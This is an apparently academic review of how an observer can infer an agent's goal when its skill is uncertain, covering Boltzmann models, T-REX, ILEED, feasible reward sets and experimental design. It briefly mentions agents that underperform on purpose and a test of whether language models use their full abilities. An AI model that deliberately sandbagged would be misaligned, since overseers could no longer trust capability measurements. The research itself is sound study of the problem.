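An observer who is free to invent a goal afterwards can find one that fits almost any set of errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's behaviour is always compatible with a desire to do exactly what it did. The proposed goal therefore has to be simple enough that the behaviour could have contradicted it, and the observer has to allow for the number of alternatives they tried. Searching a million possible goals justifies a penalty of about 14 nats. After that penalty, the shopper's true goal would still lead A by about 35 nats,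 but a goal that explained only three or four errors might lose its entire advantage.

Even a simple goal that fits well may not be the right one. In Bobu and colleagues' third case, people were trying to keep the cup away from themselves, but the paths fit the goal of avoiding the laptop. The shopper might likewise be avoiding a manufacturer that happens to put nuts in all its products. The errors would then show that something besides price matters to the shopper, but not what it is.

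### Predicting held-out behaviour

The observer can also hold out some choices, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the held-out ones. This guards against goals invented to fit a few errors, but a random sample may not reveal absorption. If a fifth of the held-out pairs have nuts in the cheaper brand, "A, with β = 1.39" will correctly predict that the shopper buys the cheaper brand 80% of the time. The observer would notice a problem only by comparing this model with a better one.

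A held-out set with a different mixture is a harder test. In a shop where half of the cheaper brands contain nuts, the model still predicts that the shopper will buy the cheaper brand 80% of the time, but the shopper does so only 50% of the time. This failure shows that the fitted goal, the fitted skill or both are wrong. It doesn't show which, because a careless shopper who found the new shop's labels confusing could produce the same result.

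Accurate predictions are also limited evidence that a fitted goal and skill are correct, since some pairs of goal and skill make identical predictions in every situation. Other pairs agree in all the situations observed so far but differ in new ones. Bellot and colleagues therefore ask which actions an agent might take after its environment changes, given uncertainty about how it represents the world. The observer also has to assume that the agent is trying, because a skill estimate that assumes full effort will be wrong if the agent underperforms on purpose.

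## What imperfect behaviour reveals about a goal

An agent's mistakes can help an observer infer its goal, although the observer can also confuse them with signs of a different goal. An agent that never makes a mistake shows only which action it thinks is best, while one that sometimes takes the second-best action and rarely the worst also shows how it ranks the others. Comparing several agents that pursue the same goal with different skill can reveal still more.

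### When errors tell more than perfection

Chan and colleagues prove an extreme case of this with a single choice between two actions. One action is worth θ points, where θ is an unknown whole number of at least 1, and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational agent always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about θ however long they watch. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. An observer who knows β and this probability can work out θ exactly, however many values it could have.

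As θ increases, mistakes become rarer and neighbouring values take longer to tell apart. If β and θ are both 1, it takes an average of about 56 choices to favour a θ of 1 over 2 by 100 to 1. If θ is 3, favouring it over 4 by the same odds takes about 270. An observer who doesn't know β learns only the product βθ.

The exact value of θ matters when the options change. If a third action worth 2.5 points becomes available, an observer needs to know θ to predict whether the agent will prefer it, and the rational agent's perfect record doesn't reveal that value.

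Limited foresight can also help reveal an agent's goal. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a lane with two other cars, and gave the driver one of four possible preferences for speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between the cars whatever its preference. When it planned only three or five steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. The observer began with 1.39 nats of uncertainty about the preference. Watching the driver removed 0.70 nats when it planned three steps ahead, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question, but only 0.004 nats when it planned seven.

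In randomly generated problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at some strength and with enough data. But the observer only benefits if its model of the irrationality is at least roughly correct. Wrongly treating every agent as Boltzmann-rational reduced accuracy by far more than any difference between the kinds of agent. A model could still help if it was slightly wrong about the type of limitation. When the agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead, an observer who modelled it as discounting the future too steeply did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

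### Behaviour that grows more common with skill

If several agents want the same thing, the more skilled ones should get more of it. Jacob and colleagues' budget model assumes a shared reward, but an observer can use this link between skill and outcome without modelling how anyone plans.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If Rᵢ is the total for demonstration i, the model is

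P(j ranks above i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to whole demonstrations, and recent methods such as *TROFI* (2025) still use it. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, whereas T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, so even the best demonstration can be far from optimal.

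Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. They gave it 12 recordings of a program at different stages of training, but not the game score. A new program trained on the reward that T-REX inferred beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the new program scored 221 and the best recording scored 32.

High scores are imperfect evidence that T-REX found the right goal. In Q\*bert, the program trained on the inferred reward scored about 32,000, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, although the inferred reward matched the real score poorly. The program had found a repeatable way of scoring that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the inferred reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX failed only in Hero, where the program scored nothing and the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

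The ranking can contain some errors. In one simulated robot task, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. It also worked on most of the robot tasks when the researchers ranked a learner's recordings from earliest to latest, assuming that later attempts were better. An observer might therefore infer a goal by watching someone practise.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need to supply a ranking by making worse demonstrations on purpose. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then makes the copy act at random in a growing fraction of steps, ranks the resulting demonstrations from least to most noisy, and gives the ranking to T-REX. Features that become rarer as noise increases probably contribute to the reward, and those equally common at every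 noise level probably don't matter. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks.

However, noise and lack of skill degrade behaviour in different ways. Suppose an observer watches bicycle couriers who all want to deliver parcels on time and also enjoy stopping at a café. The beginners among them follow an outdated map and always take the same wrong turning.

| Behaviour | As couriers become more skilled | As noise is added to a beginner's riding |
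|---|---|---|
| Delivering on time | more common | less common |
| Stopping at the café | equally common | less common |
| Taking the wrong turning | less common | less common |

Comparing couriers of different skill shows that the wrong turning is a mistake, but it doesn't reveal that the café is a goal, because even beginners can find it. Adding noise to a beginner's riding does reveal that the café is a goal, but it also makes the wrong turning look deliberate, because random steering disrupts a consistent mistake as easily as it disrupts a plan.

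In theory, a few good comparisons can narrow the possible goals quickly. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, seven randomly chosen constraints on the weights are enough to remove 99% of the ambiguity. Real comparisons are less efficient because many repeat the same information.

### Estimating expertise in each situation

A ranking treats skill as a single quantity, but people are often good at different things. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which estimates how expert each demonstrator is in each state without knowing anyone's skill beforehand. It gives every state a list of numbers, f(s), for the skills that the state requires, and gives demonstrator i a matching list, ωᵢ, for their ability at each skill. The demonstrator's expertise in that state is

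ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With N possible actions, the surrogate policy is

P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / N

Here π\* is the policy of a perfect expert. The demonstrator follows it with probability ρ, their expertise, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. If there are four actions and the expert always takes the first, a demonstrator with ρ = 0.6 takes it 70% of the time (0.6 + 0.4/4). ILEED fits the expert policy and each demonstrator's expertise together. It produces a policy but no reward, so it can predict what an expert would do without identifying the expert's goal.

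Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on three grid tasks with three simulated demonstrators. Each was expert at one task and followed the expert policy only 10% of the time in the other two. The learned policy earned an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best demonstrator. This was the only experiment in which expertise varied with the state, because allowing it to vary hadn't improved performance in the others. In chess endgames, ILEED estimated the expertise of five groups of players without seeing their ratings. It ranked the groups correctly, although its estimates for the top two were almost tied, at 0.9328 and 0.9329.

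ILEED can also confuse skill with the expert policy. Suppose a demonstrator chooses left 70% of the time and right 30%. They may be a perfect expert whose policy is to mix the two, or have an expertise of 0.4 when a perfect expert would always choose left (0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7). A second demonstrator who chooses left 90% of the time rules out the first explanation, because adding random choices to a 70:30 mixture can't produce 90%. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the expert policy if it is given the skills each state requires and the states overlap enough in those skills. The observer then can't lower its estimate of someone's expertise in one state without affecting its predictions for other states.

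The assumption that errors are random is a strong one. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) mixed the actions of a fully trained policy with those of a partly trained one, so the mistakes had a pattern. With a simulated four-legged robot, the demonstrations averaged 4,016 points, but ILEED's policy scored 1,428. Their method, which assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good policy and the same poor one, scored 6,085. Part of its advantage may come from training in the simulator, which ILEED doesn't do.

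This method can't determine which of the two shared policies is the good one without help, so it may estimate an expertise of 0.9 as 0.1. An expert has to label a few actions to settle this. Pan and colleagues used five labels, but one worked about as well. The method also depends on the demonstrators differing in expertise. Its average errors were below 0.004 when true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, but rose to between 0.03 and 0.13 when everyone's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15, making the errors about as large as the values being estimated.

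### Ruling out rewards

T-REX and ILEED both return a single best-fitting answer. Another approach keeps every reward that is compatible with what the observer knows about the demonstrators' skill. The skill variable is a declared *suboptimality*, ε, the most by which a demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. The observer takes four steps:

1. Record how often each demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there.
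2. For a candidate reward, calculate the best total that any policy could earn and the total that the demonstrator earns.
3. Discard the candidate if the difference is greater than the demonstrator's ε.
4. Repeat this for every demonstrator and keep the candidates that none of them rules out.

The remaining rewards form the *feasible reward set*. This method makes no assumption about whether mistakes are random or consistent.

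Suppose two couriers each take a shortcut on half of their trips. On the rest, one takes the main road and the other takes the ring road. The observer assigns both couriers an ε of 0.25.

| Value of shortcut, main road, ring road | First courier's shortfall | Second courier's shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | kept |
| 0.6, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | discarded |
| 0.6, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | discarded |
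| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | discarded |
| 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | kept |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | kept |

Neither courier is close to optimal under the first reward, but each one's behaviour rules out a reward that the other's allows. The fifth reward remains possible even though it favours the wrong routes, because it favours them only slightly. The last reward remains possible because an agent that values everything equally can't make a mistake.

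*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies observers who see one optimal expert and several weaker ones, as a racing team might see a professional and its test drivers. In the paper's simplest example, the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another. The optimal expert's choice shows which action is better but not by how much, so the difference could be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer knows that the weaker expert loses at most 0.2, the difference can't exceed 0.2.

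A weaker expert is therefore most informative when they act differently from the optimal one but do almost as well. An expert who acts identically adds no information, and neither does one whose ε is so large that no behaviour could exceed it. Weaker experts can narrow the set of rewards, but Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating this smaller set never takes less data in the worst case than the problem with one expert, and can take much more when the weaker experts act unpredictably.

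### Recovering a goal without an optimal expert

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. They fix the scale of the rewards by making them add up to 1 across all state-action pairs, and they assume that every declared ε is large enough not to rule out the true goal.

They first show when another demonstrator helps. The feasible set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the largest shortfall that their behaviour would have under any reward still in the set. A simpler condition is enough to guarantee this:

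ε < α / |Z|

Here |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. If the new demonstrator spends 40% of their time on new pairs and the others visited 20, any ε below 0.02 will shrink the set. The limit is low because the rewards are small on this scale.

Two theorems then limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. Both measure the error by the largest shortfall that truly optimal behaviour would have under any remaining reward. In the first, this error is at most

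‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

where d and d\* list how often the demonstrator and an optimal agent visit each state-action pair, and the first term adds up the absolute differences between them. If the differences add up to 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the error is at most 0.15. The observer can also use a weighted mixture of demonstrators, with the same weights applied to their values of ε. This theorem is useful when some demonstrator or mixture is close to optimal.

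The second theorem covers demonstrators who are all far from optimal but have different weaknesses. Suppose the optimal agent would fall short by more than δ under some wrong reward. The observer can discard that reward if some demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its limit ε under a correct reward, and the demonstrator trails the optimal agent by even more under the wrong one. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds ε. If there is such a demonstrator for every such wrong reward, the error is at most δ.

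This condition is demanding, and an observer can't check it without knowing what optimal behaviour is. It fails for the fifth reward in the couriers' table, under which someone who always took the shortcut would earn less than either courier. A small error also doesn't identify one goal, since the reward that values everything equally always remains a candidate. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore choose the remaining reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be poor. For the couriers, comparison with random riding would favour the first reward in the table.

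### Why a fixed β can fail

The same paper proves that an estimator with a fixed β for each demonstrator can remain badly wrong on data where the feasible set is almost exactly right. The proof uses two actions, the first of which is better. One good demonstrator takes the first action almost every time, and many bad ones always take the second. Suppose the good demonstrator takes the first action 99% of the time and has a β of 5, while each bad one has a β of 0.5. With ten bad demonstrators, the most likely reward is already higher for the second action, and with 21 it is higher by more than 0.5, when the largest possible difference is 1.

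The feasible set avoids this because the bad demonstrators have an ε of 1, which rules out nothing. The good demonstrator has an ε of 0.01, so the second action can be better by at most about 0.01. Adding more bad demonstrators changes neither limit.

The failure comes from assuming a positive β for demonstrators who make a consistent mistake. With any positive β, however small, the observer treats an agent's most frequent action as evidence of what it wants, and this evidence adds up. Setting β to zero for the bad demonstrators would avoid the problem, but the observer would need outside information about whom to trust. Fitting β wouldn't help, because even with one bad demonstrator, the best fit would be that the second action is better and the good demonstrator is choosing at random. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove a similar result for ranking methods such as T-REX, using an example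 in which the observer compares every demonstrator only with the worst one.

They also compared the feasible-set method with a fixed-β estimator on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent to another square. In one version, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a different portal and ignored the rest. The table gives the shortfall of optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

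| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Fixed β | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Fixed β | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more striking because the feasible-set method inferred the goal almost correctly by combining evidence from 20 poor demonstrators. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since the other estimator used a β of 1 for every demonstrator, even when skill clearly varied, and had no poor policy to compare with.

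The results were similar with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. The researchers measured how often each method assigned a higher value to a correct answer than to a nearly correct one. The feasible-set method did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The fixed-β estimator averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected from valuing every answer equally.

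### When skilled agents want something else

All these methods assume that the demonstrators share a goal. Suppose instead that the most skilled couriers also enjoy riding by the river.

| Courier | Parcels on time | Trips by the river |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 60% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 75% | 50% |
| Expert | 90% | 80% |

A reward for riding by the river explains this ranking as well as a reward for punctuality does. T-REX could assign value to both, and a delivery robot trained on the result might take scenic detours. Data from more couriers with the same pattern would reinforce the mistake. A feasible-set observer who assumed the expert was nearly optimal could also infer the wrong goal. If the detours delayed the expert by more than ε allows, the observer would rule out punctuality as the sole goal, even though it is the only goal the couriers share.

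ILEED can represent a difference in goals as a difference in skill. Suppose the river path and the road are equally fast from a junction. The expert takes the river path on 90 of 100 trips, and two less skilled couriers, who have no preference, each take it on 50. ILEED fits this perfectly by giving the less skilled couriers an expertise of zero at that junction. If they instead prefer the road and each take it on 90 trips, the best fit treats them as the experts and the real expert's choices as random. It fits better than the reverse, in which the real expert is skilled and the other two choose at random, by about 37 nats, only because there are two less skilled couriers and one expert.

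### When the declared skill is wrong

Setting ε too low is worse than setting it too high. In Poiani and colleagues' simplest example, suppose the optimal expert's action is worth 0.4 more than the weaker expert's. If the observer sets ε to 0.8, the true difference remains possible, along with many others. If the observer sets it to 0.1, every remaining reward puts the difference at 0.1 or less. The observer would then confidently predict that the optimal expert wouldn't give up 0.2 points to keep their preferred action, when they would.

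More demonstrations from the same two experts wouldn't correct this. The feasible set wouldn't become empty and alert the observer either, because a reward that values everything equally is compatible with any behaviour and any ε. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues describe an optional constraint that could expose some errors by requiring a minimum difference in performance between particular demonstrators. If no reward satisfies all the constraints, at least one of the observer's assumptions must be wrong.

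Setting ε correctly is difficult because it is measured in the units of the reward the observer is trying to find. A courier's punctuality record gives a useful limit only if the observer already knows that punctuality is what matters. When ε is unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and gradually reducing it while checking how well the result performs. That is practical for training a robot to do a known task, but an observer who doesn't know the goal has no obvious way to measure performance.

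## Choosing tests that separate skill from goal

An observer who can choose the situations in which an agent acts can avoid some of these problems. In the two-exit maze, ten runs in the easy layout settled a question that no number of runs in the hard layout could settle. Statisticians call choosing informative situations *experimental design*, and they have a standard way to score a test before running it.

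### Expected information gain

The score is the *expected information gain*, the amount by which a test should reduce the observer's uncertainty on average. *Entropy*, H, measures that uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the *bit*, which is about 0.69 nats. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and a goal known for certain has an entropy of 0. The expected gain about the goal is

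H(goal) − average of H(goal | outcome)

The average runs over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose an observer watches one run of the maze, starting with equal priors on the four pairs of goal and planning depth. In the easy layout, the agent leaves by the exit it prefers 90% of the time, whatever its planning depth. Either exit therefore makes the observer 90% sure of the goal, which reduces the entropy over goals from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. In the hard layout, seeing the agent leave by the blue exit raises the probability that it wants blue from 50% to only 64%, because a shallow planner that wants orange would usually leave by the blue exit too.

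| Layout | What the observer knows about depth | Gain about the goal | Gain about goal and depth together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | nothing | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Hard | the agent plans deeply | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Hard | the agent plans shallowly | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | nothing | 0.15 bits | 0.41 bits |

Depth is a *nuisance parameter* here, an unknown that affects the outcome but that the observer isn't trying to learn. The observer therefore averages over it when computing the information gain about the goal alone.

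The score also changes as evidence comes in. After nine blue exits in ten hard runs, the expected gain is almost zero from another hard run but 0.48 bits from an easy one. An observer who recalculated the score after each run would therefore switch to the easy layout without anyone pointing out the ambiguity.

Scoring tests on goal and skill together can lead to a different choice of test than scoring them on only one. Once the agent has gone to orange in nine of ten easy runs, its goal is nearly certain. If its depth is still unknown, a hard run would add about 0.53 bits to the joint score, almost all of it about depth. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) gives an example in which an experimenter divides one measurement's sensitivity between two unknown quantities. An equal split is best for learning both,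 but if the aim is to learn only one, it is best to devote all the sensitivity to that one. A review, *Optimal experimental design* (2024), warns that designing for both quantities and designing for one can lead to drastically different experiments.

Researchers who study perception have measured how much worse their results get when they choose tests by the wrong criterion. They usually want a person's *threshold*, the weakest stimulus the person can judge with a given accuracy. The results also depend on the *lapse rate*, how often the person errs even when the stimulus is obvious. Prins explains in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that assuming the wrong lapse rate biases the threshold estimate, while trying to measure the lapse rate precisely wastes trials. His psi-marginal method treats the lapse rate as unknown but chooses each stimulus only for what it is expected to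 reveal about the parameters of interest.

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated such tests in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*. Psi-marginal estimated thresholds about as precisely with 60 trials as the older Psi method, which targets all its parameters together, did with 120. But good test selection did not protect against a wrong model. When the simulated person's accuracy rose and then fell as the stimulus grew stronger, every method that assumed steady improvement had a median error above 4,000%, even with 120 trials. Allowing for a fall in accuracy solved the problem and, for psi-marginal, did little harm when accuracy did not fall.

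### Testing planning horizon and memory

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues scored planning tasks by how much they reveal about an agent's cognitive limits. The agent chooses a path through a branching tree of positions. Every position after the start has a hidden reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4, and the agent can reveal any of these rewards before it chooses, losing 1 point for each.

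The study had two unknowns. The *planning horizon* is how many decisions ahead the agent thinks, from one to three. *Working memory* is how many revealed rewards it can remember, either two or five, and it forgets the oldest first. All the agents were simulated, and the researchers fixed β at 2.

For each tree, Dubey and colleagues simulated 20 datasets from each of the six combinations of horizon and memory. They calculated the exact posterior for every dataset and averaged the information gained to get the tree's score. They also trained a neural network to predict these scores, which is called *amortised* inference because the work of training is spread over many later uses. The table covers trees in which every path splits in two.

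| Depth of tree | Correct in the exact benchmark | Expected gain (nats) | Correct in 120 simulated datasets | Gain predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.00 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.97 | 65% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.32 | 80% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.40 | 88% | 1.45 |

The largest possible information gain is 1.79 nats, the entropy of six equally likely combinations. The shallowest tree gave no information, because all six combinations predicted the same behaviour in it. It also gave none when the horizon was the only unknown.

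The depth-4 tree gave perfect recovery in the exact benchmark, but the depth-5 tree had the highest expected gain. Dubey and colleagues conclude that accuracy and expected gain are different ways for a test to be informative. However, the two measures may disagree only because the sample was small. The benchmark accuracies are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests one dataset for each combination, so the depth-5 tree may have failed on only one dataset. In the larger set of 120, the depth-5 tree scored higher on both measures.

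Accuracy can also mislead when it is measured on only one kind of agent. The depth-2 tree identified agents with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory every time, but its overall accuracy was one in six, so the method must have given that same answer for every agent.

The best tree also depended on what the observer wanted to save. The depth-3 tree gave the most information per reward revealed for four of the six combinations, so it might suit an observer whose participants tire quickly.

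The network ranked the four trees correctly in all five training runs, even though it identified the right combination of horizon and memory only 41% of the time. Choosing a good test was therefore easier than interpreting the result. But choosing the deepest tree would have worked just as well. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of trees they compared.

The study infers skill with the reward known. If a person reveals two rewards and then picks a path, they may think only one decision ahead, or they may dislike clicking more than the 1-point charge implies. Dubey and colleagues' model excludes the second explanation by fixing the reward. An observer who had to consider both would need to score the trees again, and the best tree for measuring horizon might be poor at distinguishing a short horizon from a dislike of clicking.

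### Testing an unknown reward

Research on choosing tests for an unknown reward usually simplifies the problem by fixing the agent's skill. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. The person never visits the other two goals, however often the observer repeats the same maze. Their method looks for a next maze where a policy based on current beliefs would lose the most reward compared with one based on the true reward. This avoids using demonstrations to learn details that would never affect performance, although an observer who wants to know the goal for its own sake may care about those details. The method models the person as a Boltzmann agent whose β the observer has to judge.

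*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) chooses environments by information gain instead. The method first cycles through all the available environments, because its early guess at the reward is too poor to show which ones are informative. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to add the most information about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The main analysis assumes that β is known, but the researchers prove that their guarantees still hold for a wrong value, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the person is.

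The maze calculation shows that the formula for expected gain can handle an unknown goal and an unknown skill at once. None of these experiments dealt with both unknowns together, so the evidence for choosing tests to infer both is mostly theoretical.

### Practical designs

An observer can often improve a test without calculating any scores, for example by offering the agent easy and hard versions of the same choice, as in the maze. The observer can infer the goal from the easy version and use the hard one to check whether limited skill can explain the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

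This design assumes that only the difficulty changes. A map makes the orange exit easier to find without changing its value to the agent, but moving the exit closer also shortens the walk. Even if the map is the only difference, an agent that could find the orange exit but dislikes long searches will behave like one that can't find it.

The observer can also look for situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour at every plausible skill level. Suppose left is worth 1 point more than right under goal A and 1 point less under goal B, and β is between 0.5 and 3. Under goal A, the agent chooses left between 62% and 95% of the time, and under goal B, between 5% and 38%. These ranges don't overlap, so with enough choices the observer can tell the goals apart without knowing β. The hard layout fails this check because an agent that wants blue leaves by the blue exit 90% of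 the time, and an agent that wants orange does so between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on its depth. The check requires some minimum level of skill, since an agent that chooses at random behaves the same way under every goal. It also assumes that the true goal is among the candidates.

A third design is to measure skill first on a task with a known goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did to calibrate β. This task reveals nothing about the unknown goal, so an observer who scores tests one at a time by their gain about the goal would never choose it, but it can make the next test more informative. If only the hard layout is available, learning the agent's depth first raises the average gain from the next run from 0.15 bits to 0.27. Using both trials on the hard layout would yield only 0.22 bits.

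Everitt and colleagues used this design to test whether language models make full use of their abilities. For a task of building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, the researchers first recorded the model's errors when estimating heights was all it had to do. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made the same errors while choosing blocks, and calculated

(actual height − random height) / (simulated height − random height)

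If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulation predicted 17 cm and the model's towers averaged 16 cm, the score would be 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. The score assumes that the model tries its best when its only task is to estimate heights, and a low score doesn't show what else the model might be pursuing.

The fourth design varies the stakes while keeping the difficulty fixed. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to go right when a series of clicks or flashes was fast and left when it was slow. The rats sometimes erred even on the clearest trials, which researchers usually attribute to inattention or clumsy movements. The team then changed how much water the rats received for correctly going right. Inattention should have made the error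 rates change for both fast and slow series, while clumsy movements should have left both unchanged.

Only errors on fast series changed. They fell when the reward for going right rose from 24 to 36 microlitres, and rose in another group when that reward dropped to 16. On occasional trials where a light showed which side to choose, the rats were almost always correct whatever the reward, so they had no general bias towards the side with more water. Pisupati and colleagues conclude that the rats were deliberately trying the other side because they were unsure what each action was worth. Each group had only three rats, but the selective effect appeared again when the researchers sometimes rewarded a wrong choice. An observer who had fitted one fixed error rate as the rats' skill would have missed this effect.

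Changing stakes and difficulty separately helps to distinguish several causes of error.

| Cause of the errors | Higher stakes, same difficulty | Lower difficulty, same stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice noise | errors become rarer | no change |
| Limited search or ability | no change | errors become rarer |
| Another goal | errors stop once the stakes outweigh it | no change |

The middle row assumes that the agent doesn't think harder when more is at stake. If it does, errors from limited search will also become rarer, although a strict time limit may prevent this. The observer also needs to know something the agent values to raise the stakes. Money will probably work for a shopper, but if the agent's goals are entirely unknown, the observer may be offering more of something it doesn't want.

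### Thinking time as a separate signal

The time an agent takes can distinguish explanations that predict the same choice. After the ten hard runs in the maze, the observer can't tell an agent that wants blue from a shallow planner that wants orange. But the shallow planner may search for orange before giving up and heading for blue. Suppose the planner pauses for a long time in 70% of runs, and an agent that wants blue does so in 20%. One long pause would then raise the probability that the agent wants orange from 33% to 64%.

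*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) tested whether people use timing as evidence of a player's goal. It analysed 95 people who solved puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes a box to a target, and then judged which of two targets another player was aiming for. In puzzles with one easy and one hard target, they planned for an average of 2.84 seconds when solving for the easy target and 7.75 seconds for the hard one. As observers, they gave the easy target a probability of 0.69 before seeing any moves. This rose to 0.86 if the player made the key move quickly, but only to 0.75 after a long pause.

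When actions were informative, they had a much larger effect, moving the average probability of a target between 0.24 and 0.81. Adding thinking time to the researchers' best model of these judgements improved the model for puzzles with an easy and a hard target, but not overall. Thinking time therefore seems most useful when the moves are ambiguous.

The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard theory of quick decisions, explains why decision time carries information about value. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. If one option is much better, the evidence builds up quickly and the decision is fast. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this link to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

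*Time will tell* (2018) proves that response times can replace some assumptions about the noise in people's choices. They could help identify the kind of noise in Haile and colleagues' theorem, which can lead an agent to choose blue even though orange is better, because blue usually looks slightly better but occasionally looks far worse. If decisions are faster when the options look further apart, that agent would choose blue slowly and orange very quickly. An agent that preferred blue and had ordinary symmetric noise would choose blue quickly and orange slowly. The timing data may already exist, since many experiments record time stamps even though they weren't designed to study response times, according to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025).

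However, a person may pause for a long time because the options are nearly equal in value, because the problem is difficult, or because the person is slow. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that chess players rated 2000 or above thought longest in blitz games when the gap between the best moves was about a tenth of a pawn. This fits the idea that close decisions take longer, but it doesn't separate closeness from other kinds of difficulty.

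A slow thinker with an easy goal could look like a fast thinker with a hard one. Comparing each player with their own usual speed removes part of the ambiguity. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), which analyses more than 15 million moves, first adjusts thinking times for the time limit and the stage of the game. As a further check, it subtracts each player's average time over the other positions studied, so that a position doesn't look hard just because a slow player faced it.

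Time and choices can also provide separate measures of skill. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 400 older adults who described a route through a supermarket to collect ingredients. Their model has one parameter, equivalent to β, for how well a person chooses, and four for effort: speaking time, length of description, number of exchanges with the assessor, and pauses. In partly simulated data, changing one parameter had almost no effect on the estimates of the others. However, the model estimates choice and effort from separate parts of the data, which weakens this evidence. Like Dubey and colleagues, Kang and colleagues held the goal fixed.

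### The cost of checking every pair

Joint inference needs a prediction for every goal at every skill level, and the list of goals can be very long. In a task where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* notes that 9 to 11 blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. With 800 words, 20 search budgets and 5 values of β, the observer must consider 80,000 combinations.

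With an anytime algorithm, one long search covers all 20 budgets, and changing β only requires recalculating the choice probabilities. The observer still needs 800 long searches, one for each word.

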